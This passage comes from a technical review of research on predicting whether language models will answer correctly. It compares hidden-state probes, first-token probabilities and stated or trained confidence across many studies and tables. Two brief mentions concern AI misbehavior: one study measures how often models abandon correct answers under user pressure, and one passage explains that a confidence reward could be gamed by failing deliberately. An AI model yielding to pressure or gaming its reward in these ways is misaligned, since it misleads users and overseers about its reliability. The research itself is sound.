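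However, when two models succeed on mostly the same questions, that overlap can hide only part of a private signal. Suppose models A and B both answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, both miss another 40, and each alone answers 10 of the rest correctly. Suppose also that each model's hidden states perfectly predict whether that model will be right and carry no other information. A's states then predict A's results with an AUROC of 1, while B's states predict them with an AUROC of 0.80, because B's success matches A's on 80 of the 100 questions. A perfect private signal would therefore leave a gap of 0.20 on the full test set. The near-zero gaps that Ashuach and colleagues found make a strong private signal unlikely, unless the outside model also represents questions much better.

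### Testing only where the models disagree

To look for a weaker signal, Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other missed. On TriviaQA, this left between 1,588 and 2,320 of the 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models. With this restriction, a target model's own hidden states beat the other models' states for all three target models on all three factual datasets. Small neural networks gave the same result as linear probes. In math, a model's own states still had no advantage.

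Ashuach and colleagues report a factual gain of about 5%. This is a percentage of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, so the difference in AUROC is smaller. In an extended version of the experiment, the nine factual differences for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 and averaged 0.022.

The extended version added Qwen3-32B as a fourth target and as another outside predictor of the smaller models. A larger model probably represents questions in more detail, which makes it a harder baseline to beat. The table shows this version's results at the best layer, not averaged over layers. Each cell gives the AUROC from the target's own states minus the AUROC from the best other model's states, first on the full test set and then on the disagreements.

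| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.011, +0.056 | +0.031, +0.081 | +0.024, +0.035 | −0.004, +0.005 | −0.028, −0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.011, +0.065 | −0.007, +0.030 | −0.012, +0.042 | −0.010, −0.007 | −0.009, −0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.009, +0.033 | −0.005, +0.039 | 0.000, +0.031 | +0.004, +0.011 | −0.029, −0.096 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.005, +0.005 | +0.001, +0.012 | −0.003, +0.045 | −0.016, +0.001 | −0.018, +0.015 |

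The factual result held only partly for the larger model, Qwen3-32B. Averaged over layers, its own states had a statistically significant advantage on TriviaQA (0.022) and HotpotQA (0.015) but not on Mintaka. At the best layer, only the HotpotQA advantage was significant, although Ashuach and colleagues also describe the TriviaQA advantage as significant.

The large negative numbers for GSM1K deserve little weight because the three smaller models disagreed with one another on only 142 to 216 of its problems. With such a small sample, taking the best layer from several outside models but from only one target model also favors the outside models.

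All the probes did badly on questions where the models disagreed, but the table doesn't show how badly. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.081 was 15.5% of the distance from the outside probe's score to 1. That distance was therefore about 0.52, so the outside probe scored about 0.48 and Gemma's own probe about 0.56. The same calculation for all three smaller models and all three factual datasets gives 0.53 to 0.59 for own states and 0.48 to 0.55 for the best outside states. On the full test sets, own states scored about 0.75 to 0.81, so most of the probes' success came from questions on which the models agreed.

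### Why the disagreement test can exaggerate the gap

The 100-question example shows a problem with this test. The probe on B's states learned from all 100 questions, where A usually succeeds when B does, so it predicts A's success from B's information about itself. On the 20 disagreements, A is right exactly when B is wrong, which makes that information misleading. The probe gets all 20 backwards and has an AUROC of 0.

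As a result, a probe on A's states can outperform one on B's even if A's states contain no information about A. Suppose A's states are useless, so their probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on both the full test set and the disagreements. If the probe on B's states has an AUROC of 0.8 on the full test set but 0 on the disagreements, A's probe scores higher on the disagreements despite being no better than chance.

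A model's opinion of its own answer usually matches the truth, so a probe trained on correctness may be detecting that opinion instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested probes on four models in cases where the opinion was wrong, using hidden states taken after the answer. The probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

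Ashuach and colleagues chose not to retrain the probes on the disagreements because that would create the opposite problem. A probe on B's states could then learn to predict that A will succeed whenever B is likely to fail. In the example, it would score a perfect 1 using only the information in B's states about B's own success. A neutral design would train and test on equal numbers of questions that both models get right, both get wrong, only A gets right and only B gets right, so that B's success would not help predict A's.

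Ashuach and colleagues do discuss another objection, that the disagreements may be unusually hard questions and that this change in the data might itself favor a model's own states. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, but the outside probes' scores fell further. That is a reasonable answer to a general change in difficulty, but not to the problem of reversed information, which would also make the outside probes' scores fall further.

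The same ambiguity affects their results by layer. On factual questions, the gap was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the probed layers, and kept growing with depth. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because the model gradually retrieves stored facts as it processes the question. But B also retrieves facts gradually, so its misleading signal should grow with depth too, and the pattern is consistent with private information in either model.

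The disagreement test is still useful, because only a model with private information can produce reversed information. If neither model had any, the one that represents questions better would probably win in both directions, so own states would win in only one. An advantage for own states in both directions suggests that at least one model has a private signal. Ashuach and colleagues found gaps on factual questions in every pair of models. If only one of their three models had a private signal, the other two should have shown no such gap between them, so at least two probably have one.

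The test can't measure the size of that signal, because the gap combines what A's states reveal about A with how much B's states lower the outside probe's score. The outside probes scored close to 0.5, not far below it, which suggests that this second effect was modest. However, clues from the questions may have raised their scores. For example, a model's weakness on certain topics still helps to predict its failures when another model succeeds.

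For math, the bias makes the negative result more convincing. A private signal in either model should have widened the gap, and the models in each pair disagreed on at least 2,500 MATH problems, yet there was almost no gap at any depth. This may be because success on a math problem depends mostly on the problem's structure, which any capable model can represent. It may also be because a model's particular mistakes arise while it writes out the solution, too late for the prompt-final state to show them.

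### How much of the signal belongs to the model

Both papers support the conclusion that, on ordinary test sets, another capable model trained on the target's record predicts the target's correctness about as well as the target's own states do. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on a broad exam, while Ashuach and colleagues used simple probes on smaller models and five other datasets. A high AUROC on such a test set is therefore poor evidence that a model has special access to what it knows.

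Prompt-final states probably contain a little model-specific information about factual recall, but too little to matter much for prediction on a typical test set. Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that models have little or no private information seems to conflict with this, but they did not score disagreements separately, and a small factual signal could easily be lost in their overall results. MMLU also mixes factual recall with reasoning, and Ashuach and colleagues found no such signal for reasoning.

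Two studies of other kinds of self-prediction also found little that was specific to the model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) found that, across 20 leading models, stated confidence was no longer related to performance once the questions on which all models agreed were removed. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using hidden states at the end of a prompt to predict a model's accuracy on whole types of task, after accounting for how difficult those tasks were for other models.

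Kim and Moon probed three models and found no reliable advantage in using a model's own hidden states over those of the other two. Each probe had only about 23 kinds of task to learn from, so they could have missed a small advantage. They later found a model-specific signal in the probabilities that models gave to their own answers. Averaged over just five questions per kind of task, these probabilities partly tracked where a model was unusually strong or weak, while other models' probabilities on the same questions did not.

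Even if a model's own hidden states predicted its behavior clearly better than another model's did, that wouldn't show that the model monitors itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that everything a language model computes passes through its hidden states. A probe can read the sentiment of a sentence from them, but nobody takes this as evidence that the model is examining its own representation of sentiment. Similarly, the hidden states could differ between facts the model has stored and facts it lacks without the model using that difference to judge what it knows.

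Models mostly share this signal, which helps with practical forecasting. *LLM Router* (2026) uses an open-weight model's hidden states to predict which of several other models will answer a question correctly, including commercial models whose hidden states are unavailable.

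## First-token probabilities compared with probes

A probe needs a pass over the prompt, and that pass also produces the first-token probabilities. A probe that predicts the model's behavior no better than those probabilities therefore has little practical use, even if it shows something about the model's internals.

### From hidden state to score

The output layer has one vector of weights for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies each vector by the final-layer state at the last prompt token, which gives each token a number called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

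$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?", its hidden state has only two numbers, (1, 2), and its vocabulary has four tokens. One of the tokens is "I", the start of "I don't know".

| Token | Weights | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.644 |
| Sydney | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.237 |
| Melbourne | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.087 |
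| I | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0.032 |

The top probability is 0.644, and the margin between the two best options is 0.644 − 0.237 = 0.407. The entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is 0.95. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if all four were equally likely. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) convert entropy $H$ into a confidence score, $1 - H/\ln K$, using only the $K = 100$ most probable tokens. With the four tokens here, $K = 4$ and the score is 0.32.

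Researchers predict refusals by adding up the probabilities of tokens that usually begin a refusal. In the example, the total is 0.032. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the log-odds of refusal tokens against all other tokens, which here is $\ln(0.032/0.968) \approx -3.4$.

The top probability, margin and entropy do not depend on which token has which probability. If a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, swapping the logits for Canberra and Sydney would make its answer wrong but leave all three scores unchanged. These scores predict correctness only to the extent that the model's probabilities are more spread out when its answer is wrong, so they miss confident errors.

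Unlike first-token probabilities, scores based on the whole answer can be computed only after the model has written it. The most common is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses as a baseline for probes. Including more tokens doesn't necessarily make the score better, because averaging can hide an improbable first token. If an answer's first token has a probability of 0.1 and the next nine are certain, the mean log-probability is $\ln(0.1)/10 = -0.23$, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.79. Seo and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3-8B answers a question about Obama with "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The token probabilities start near zero, then rise almost to 1 as the model completes the familiar title.

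Kazei found that mean log-probability only weakly indicated whether Qwen3-1.7B's answers were correct. It averaged about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for incorrect ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Refusals also had high mean log-probabilities because they are fluent, predictable text.

### When the first token carries the answer

First-token probabilities should work best when the first token settles the answer, as with a multiple-choice letter. But even on multiple-choice questions, a chat model may begin "I believe the answer is A", where the first token is not an answer letter, or "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is an answer letter but not the one the model chooses. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token often does not match the written answer in models trained to follow instructions.

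Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) fixed much of this in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They started the model's reply for it, with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", and took the most probable letter as the answer. Across 14 benchmarks, this raised average accuracy for all eight models they tested, by between 1.8 points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. On MMLU, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. The probabilities also became better calibrated, meaning they matched actual success rates more closely. Comparing a probe with first-token probabilities without this step could easily overstate the probe's advantage.

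Refusals often have a recognizable opening. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gives "I" a probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while on harmless ones the top token, "Here", averages 0.26. But "I" can also begin an ordinary answer, so a list of refusal openings has to be chosen to suit the model and task.

The first token is least useful when it is a formatting mark, a word such as "The", or the start of a reasoning trace. For reasoning models, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, insert an empty thinking section and read the probabilities after it. This works for recognizing refusals, greetings and thanks, which is their goal. For a math problem, it would give the probabilities for an answer without reasoning, which may differ from the answer the model reaches after reasoning.

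Measuring output probabilities a few tokens into the response doesn't help much. A reasoning model may assign high probability to its next token and still fail the problem. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used next-token entropy and the length of the text so far to predict success on math problems. Eight tokens into the reasoning, the two together had an AUROC of 0.59, more than 0.21 below a probe at the same point. By about 32 tokens, the gap had grown to 0.39.

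### Asking for one word

Seo and colleagues compared first-token confidence with probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their confidence score is the average of the $n$ highest first-token probabilities, with $n$ chosen between 1 and 30 using the training data. Their three-layer probe takes all 4,096 numbers of a hidden state as input. On Mintaka's trivia questions, confidence had an AUROC of 0.649 and the probe had 0.771.

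They then added an instruction to answer in one word, a method they call Semantic Compression by Answering in One word (SCAO). When they asked for an explanation of *Breaking Dawn*, the model's most likely first token under the ordinary prompt repeated the book's title. Under the one-word prompt it was "Tw", the start of *Twilight*, the series name. Naming the series requires knowledge of the book, unlike repeating its title. Across 2,152 such requests, the top first token repeated part of the subject's name 84.5% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 12.1% under the one-word prompt.

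On Mintaka, the one-word prompt raised the AUROC of confidence to 0.721, closing more than half the gap to the probe. The table gives results for all four datasets, before and after Seo and colleagues removed easily guessed question types or kept the test topics out of training.

| Test questions | Confidence, ordinary prompt | Confidence, one-word prompt | Probe | Probe joined with one-word confidence |
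|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.649 | 0.721 | 0.771 | 0.794 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.646 | 0.720 | 0.757 | 0.779 |
| Mintaka, the same, with new topics | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| HotpotQA | 0.749 | 0.777 | 0.806 | 0.834 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ParaRel | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.888 | 0.890 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.595 | 0.731 | 0.703 | 0.761 |
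| Explain | 0.495 | 0.629 | 0.847 | 0.854 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.506 | 0.623 | 0.686 | 0.700 |

The probe did best on all four original datasets, but on new topics it trailed one-word confidence by 0.027 on Mintaka and 0.028 on ParaRel. The 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the same reversal, with the probe behind by 0.014 on Mintaka and 0.059 on ParaRel. The Mintaka gaps are small enough to be noise, but the ParaRel gaps are less likely to be, because its new topics include about 14,000 test questions.

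One-word confidence ranked questions better than the probe, but it was barely more accurate when used with a cutoff learned on the old topics. For the 8B model on new topics, one-word confidence was 66.8% accurate on Mintaka and 67.9% on ParaRel, compared with 66.7% and 66.8% for the probe.

The comparison also favors confidence because Seo and colleagues used an improved, one-word prompt for the confidence score but report no stand-alone probe on that prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the probe beat confidence in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and test set, including every test with new topics. The reversal may therefore be due as much to the better prompt as to the use of probabilities. A probe trained on hidden states from the one-word prompt would settle this.

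First-token confidence works poorly on Explain's free-form questions. With the ordinary prompt, it was no better than chance, perhaps because the first token usually repeats the subject's name. The one-word prompt raised it to 0.629, below both the probe's 0.847 and the 0.694 of Seo and colleagues' text-only classifier. A long explanation counts as wrong if it contains any factual error, and one word can't reveal much about facts that come several sentences later.

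The text-only classifier was also the stronger baseline on the original ParaRel, but one-word confidence was far better on ParaRel's new topics. A study that uses only one of these baselines can therefore greatly overstate the probe's advantage.

Seo and colleagues gave the neural network the top 30 first-token probabilities along with the hidden state. With the one-word prompt, this combined predictor beat the 8B model's probe in every test, by 0.002 to 0.058, with the largest gain on ParaRel's new topics. But it sometimes did worse than confidence alone. It scored 0.749 on Mintaka's new topics, against 0.755 for confidence, and 0.708 against 0.745 for the 70B model on ParaRel's new topics. The combined predictor was trained on the old topics, so it probably still relied on hidden-state patterns that no longer held.

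### Why one number can transfer better than thousands

The confidence score's AUROC depends on only one fitted setting, the number of probabilities to average. The probe has about 413,000 adjustable weights, and Mintaka provides at most 7,583 questions to train them. The probe can learn which training topics the model is bad at, which doesn't help on new topics. The confidence score can't learn this because an average of a few probabilities doesn't identify the topic.

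Seo and colleagues add an explanation based on the output layer, which multiplies the hidden state by each token's weights. This resembles searching a database for the entry closest to a query. If the model has stored the answer, the state should be close to that answer's token, whatever the topic. The model learned to compare states and tokens this way from its entire training text, rather than from a few thousand labeled questions. On this view, asking for one word helps because it removes the grammatical words that could otherwise rank first.

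However, changes in the test questions complicate the results. One-word confidence rose from 0.720 to 0.755 when Mintaka's topics changed, though almost nothing in it was fitted to the training topics, so the new questions must be easier to rank by confidence. The probe's drop from 0.757 to 0.728 may therefore understate how much the change of topic harmed it.

A predictor based on a single number can also be unstable. The score for first-token confidence under the ordinary prompt fell from 0.710 to 0.595 on ParaRel's new topics, even though little about this predictor was learned from the training topics. One possible reason is that the new test combines 16 kinds of fact. For some kinds, the model may tend to begin its answer with "the" or a repeated name, which raises the first-token probability whether or not the model has stored the answer.

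The probe's complexity may also matter more than its source. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a much simpler probe that often transferred well to new kinds of factual question, though they didn't compare it with first-token probabilities. But another simple probe, a linear one that Mrykhin and Malykh trained for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets (trivia, school math and medical exams), scored only 0.51 to 0.57 on the third.

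### Other comparisons on factual questions

How well first-token probabilities predict may depend on which token the researcher uses. Gabriel and Wang generate the answer greedily and use the first token with content, skipping any spaces, punctuation or prefix such as "Answer:". Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, their entropy-based score had an average AUROC of 0.875 on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 0.764 on TriviaQA. They did not test any probes, but their individual results ranged from 0.727 to 0.895, so the score a probe has to beat varies widely with the model and the questions.

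In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared output probabilities with hidden states for six models on TriviaQA and MMLU. They applied the output layer to every layer's hidden states (the logit lens) and computed features such as entropy from the resulting probabilities. In 11 of 12 comparisons, a classifier on these features had a higher AUROC than one on the hidden state at the first answer position. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.790 with the probability features and 0.647 with the hidden state.

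The features covered every token of the answer as well as every layer, so this isn't a fair test of first-token probabilities. The hidden-state classifier was a random forest, which is an unusual choice. A random forest splits the data on one number at a time, so it may be poor at combining thousands of weak clues that a linear probe would add up. The result still shows that turning hidden states into probabilities can make their information easier for some classifiers to use.

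### What a middle layer can add

A probe can use parts of the hidden state that hardly affect the output. If the state in the Canberra example had a third number recording whether the subject is familiar, and every token had a weight of 0 for it, the logits and probabilities would stay the same, but a probe could read the third number. Real output layers may not ignore any direction completely, but changes along some directions can have very little effect on the probabilities.

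*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that a model can hold information it doesn't use in its answer. On trials where the model output the wrong value, a linear probe on the final-layer state identified the right one, out of about 50, 73.9% of the time. The top probability and the entropy can't identify the right value because neither depends on which tokens the probabilities belong to. The full list of probabilities might, for instance if the right value often ranked second.

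Middle layers may be even more useful, because the last layers have to produce the next token. If the next token is "The", a middle layer may already represent the person or place the answer will name, while the final layer mostly represents "The". Kazei found that correctness was easiest to predict near the middle of Qwen3-1.7B, whereas a probe for refusal did best at the deepest layer, where the opening word is formed. In Mrykhin and Malykh's tests of probes applied before the answer, the best layer was typically 9 to 11 layers from the end, in models with 28 to 64 layers.

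Liu and colleagues applied the output layer to each layer's hidden states and used the resulting features to predict correctness. For all six models, features from the earlier layers together predicted correctness better than features from the final layer alone. But the earlier layers supplied many more features, which may explain some of the gain.

None of these comparisons gave a correctness classifier the full list of first-token probabilities. Kainan and Zychlinski gave the full list to a classifier that predicted the type of reply, and it reached at least 97% accuracy, although a greeting and a harmful request are easy to tell apart from the text. Training a correctness classifier on the full list would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the hidden layers and how much from comparing the probe with a single number.

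## Asking the model how confident it is

Some commercial models return only text, so their users cannot run a probe or read first-token probabilities. They can still ask the model how likely it is to answer a question correctly.

### Ways to ask before the model answers

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a number. Liu and colleagues ask for an integer from 0 to 100 and tell the model not to answer the question. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also tells the model to think briefly about how many steps the problem needs and how an attempt could fail.

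A yes-or-no question can give a finer score if token probabilities are available. The researcher asks "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the reply. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Researchers more often use this method to judge an answer the model has already written, and they call the result P(True).

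A model can also be trained to estimate its chances of success. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, did this and called the estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". An extra output, trained on the model's past successes and failures, computes P(IK) from the hidden state. The model doesn't write the number itself, so P(IK) is more like a probe than like stated confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe its performance as satisfactory, except on new kinds of task.

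*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating the chance of success from judging a finished answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 7 of 10 attempts. Before it answers, the best estimate is 70% for every attempt. Afterward, it might be 95% for an attempt with sound reasoning and 10% for one with a visible mistake.

Waiting for the answer takes about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation, by Kale's estimate, but it also gives the model more information to base its confidence on. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used linear probes to predict the confidence a model would later state about its answer. Probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, while probes on a state just after the answer explained about 75%.

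### Stated confidence in six models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six models to state their confidence as a percentage before answering. Each table cell gives the AUROC of this stated confidence, followed by the AUROC of the probe trained on TriviaQA.

| Model | TriviaQA | Notable people | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502, 0.804 | 0.499, 0.722 | 0.500, 0.732 | 0.623, 0.858 | 0.500, 0.680 | 0.540, 0.534 |
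| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.580, 0.826 | 0.594, 0.708 | 0.694, 0.880 | 0.913, 0.835 | 0.665, 0.770 | 0.598, 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.643, 0.758 | 0.637, 0.800 | 0.758, 0.842 | 0.517, 0.837 | 0.531, 0.586 | 0.513, 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.619, 0.735 | 0.605, 0.825 | 0.577, 0.879 | 0.499, 0.847 | 0.563, 0.638 | 0.503, 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.570, 0.796 | 0.625, 0.760 | 0.705, 0.880 | 0.617, 0.782 | 0.558, 0.645 | 0.525, 0.579 |
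| Ministral 8B | 0.515, 0.734 | 0.500, 0.680 | 0.554, 0.840 | 0.500, 0.844 | 0.502, 0.670 | 0.577, 0.578 |

The probe scored higher in 33 of the 36 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The clearest exception was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe 0.835. Recognizing that 531 times 955 is harder than 5 plus 2 requires no self-knowledge, so this high score may only mean that stated confidence tracks the difficulty of the problem.

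The choice of layer also lowered the probe's score. The researchers used layer 76 of Llama 3.3 70B because it worked best on TriviaQA. At layer 32, the best layer for arithmetic, the probe scored 0.979. Choosing the best layer for each dataset would also reverse the other two exceptions, both on GSM8K, but it requires labeled results from each dataset.

The request for a percentage confidence was also at a disadvantage because it contained no examples, whereas the probe read the end of a prompt that contained three example questions with answers. Another wording might have worked better. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* criticizes most existing benchmarks for relying on a single wording.

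### Why many scores are close to 0.5

A model that states the same confidence for every question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie and counts as half. In nine of the 36 comparisons above, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.503. The most likely explanation is that the models gave nearly the same number every time. Llama 3.1 8B, which accounts for four of the nine, is listed without the "Instruct" label. If it was the base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, it may not have followed the request to state its confidence.

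A model's stated confidence can be useful and still get a low AUROC if it varies too little. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and 100 incorrectly. It states 90% confidence on 180 questions, of which it gets 98 right, and 50% on the other 20, of which it gets 2 right. The 50% rating is a good warning of an error, since 18 of those 20 answers are wrong. But of the 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, 1,764 are in the right order, 164 are in the wrong order and 8,072 are tied. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,764 + 4,036)/10,000 = 0.58.

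Reading the model's output probabilities instead of a written number breaks most ties between confidence scores. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared several signals in conversations where a user tried to change the model's answer. Before the user's attempt, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.564, while P(True), the answer's likelihood and a probe all scored about 0.85. However, P(True) judges a finished answer, so this result doesn't show that a yes-or-no question would work as well before the model answers.

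Another way to reduce ties is to ask the model which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly, then combine many such choices into a ranking. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite a study in which this brought small gains.

### Other models, including newer ones

Liu and colleagues tested six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The confidence that the models stated before answering had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74 on TriviaQA but only 0.49 to 0.54 on MMLU. A random forest trained on the hidden state at the first answer position did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.742 and the random forest 0.616, though the random forest may have made poor use of the hidden states. Asking for confidence after the answer did not always help, and for Gemma on TriviaQA it lowered the AUROC to 0.592.

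Kale tested two commercial models from 2026 and five open-weight ones on sets of factual, logic and math questions. In each cell, the first AUROC is for confidence stated before the answer and the second for confidence stated after it.

| Model | Factual | Logic | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.72, 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.77, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.79 |
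| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.55 | 0.53, 0.57 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.57, 0.59 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.62, 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67, 0.71 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.66, 0.69 |

Larger Qwen3 models seem to predict their own success better than smaller ones, at least on factual and math questions. But the commercial models were no better than Qwen3-32B at predicting their success on factual questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better than chance on math until it had answered.

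On the open-weight models, Kale's probes beat confidence stated before the answer by an average of 0.11 on factual questions, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on math. Other averages in the paper imply smaller leads, of 0.04 to 0.08. The math lead almost disappeared for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, where the probe scored 0.67 at its best-calibrated layer and stated confidence scored 0.66. These probes read the state at the end of the confidence request, so they could use whatever the model computed in response to it.

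Kale then improved the probes by training them to predict a second probe's estimate of the probability of success, rather than whether each answer was right or wrong. The second probe used the hidden state after the answer, but the new probes still needed only the earlier state to make predictions. Their average AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.731 on factual questions, from 0.628 to 0.696 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.652 on math.

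### Giving the model its own record

A model might predict its own behavior better if it were given information about its past behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* tested this with nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. The models predicted rates of behavior, such as how often in each school subject they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so it reflects whether a model can predict where it tends to fail, rather than which individual questions it will fail on.

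When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behavior. Some models again gave constant replies. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to pressure 0% of the time in every subject. Showing the models their own measured behavior in other situations raised the correlation to 0.19. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record, so the models had no advantage in using it to predict their own behavior.

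The models predicted themselves somewhat better when they saw the exact test questions, with a correlation of 0.24. Asking them what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked just as well, at 0.28. On the capability tests, which come closest to predicting correctness, the correlation was 0.43 for questions about the model itself and 0.40 for questions about AI in general. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.62. The newer frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones.

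### Training a model to state its confidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained models to write a confidence score and then an answer. For each training question, the model makes several attempts, and the share that succeed, $\hat{p}$, becomes the target. An attempt that states confidence $s$ gets the reward

$$r = -(s - \hat{p})^2$$

If six of eight attempts succeed, the target is 0.75, so stating 75% earns 0 and stating 95% earns −0.04. A separate reward for correct answers applies only to the answer text. Otherwise, the model could earn a perfect confidence reward by failing every question and stating 0%.

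The main gain they report is in calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher groups questions with similar stated confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert a_m - c_m \rvert$$

where group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ questions, $a_m$ is the model's accuracy on them and $c_m$ is its average stated confidence. After training on math alone, Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.09 on math, down from 0.54, and 0.14 on factual questions, down from 0.66. Li and colleagues also trained a probe and a separate text-only model on correctness labels. Both could improve calibration on math, but the improvement often did not carry over to programming and factual questions.

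Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a simplified version of this method. On math problems, the model's ECE was 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508. It answered 83% of the problems correctly, and a model that always gives 83% as its confidence would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way had a higher AUROC of 0.681.

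The training method can cause this collapse. It compares several attempts at the same question, which all share one target. If the model states the same confidence in every attempt, they all get the same confidence reward, so the comparison provides no signal for improving the number. Finlay and colleagues had this problem with their own method, in which the model states its confidence both before and after answering. They solved it by training the first number alone for 100 to 400 steps. Their best results, AUROCs of about 0.80 on math, are for the second number, so they don't show how well the first one ranks questions.

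*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) returns to the P(IK) approach, in which the model writes nothing. It adds a special token after the prompt and trains a small classifier on that token's hidden state. It also trains extra weights that affect only this token, so the model's answers don't change.

For Qwen3-8B, IntroLM had an AUROC of 0.891 on a mixture of MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and 0.863 on HotpotQA questions with supporting passages. The same classifier scored 0.871 and 0.810 when applied to the ordinary last prompt token, so the special token and its extra weights added 0.02 to 0.05. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, which saw only the text, scored 0.758 and 0.718. It probably could not read the whole prompt on HotpotQA, since the prompts averaged about 1,500 tokens and the researchers put the limit for such classifiers at 512. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues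 did not test stated confidence, so the size of IntroLM's advantage over asking the model how confident it is remains unknown.

### What labels can and cannot fix

Most of these comparisons are between a trained probe and a model that is asked for its confidence without being trained to estimate it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of labeled trivia questions but gave the models no feedback before asking for their confidence. Kale trained probes on about 1,000 labeled questions per dataset.

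A probe has the disadvantage of requiring a set of questions with known answers, whereas asking the model works immediately. If enough labeled questions are available, the probe's higher score is a good reason to use it.

The difference matters more for the claim that hidden states contain self-knowledge that the model fails to express. Kale draws this conclusion from the probe's lead, but a probe can also learn from its labels which topics the model is bad at. On TriviaQA, text-only classifiers with the same kind of training beat stated confidence for all six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested. Kale did not include a text-only classifier, so information in the question could account for some or all of the probe's lead.

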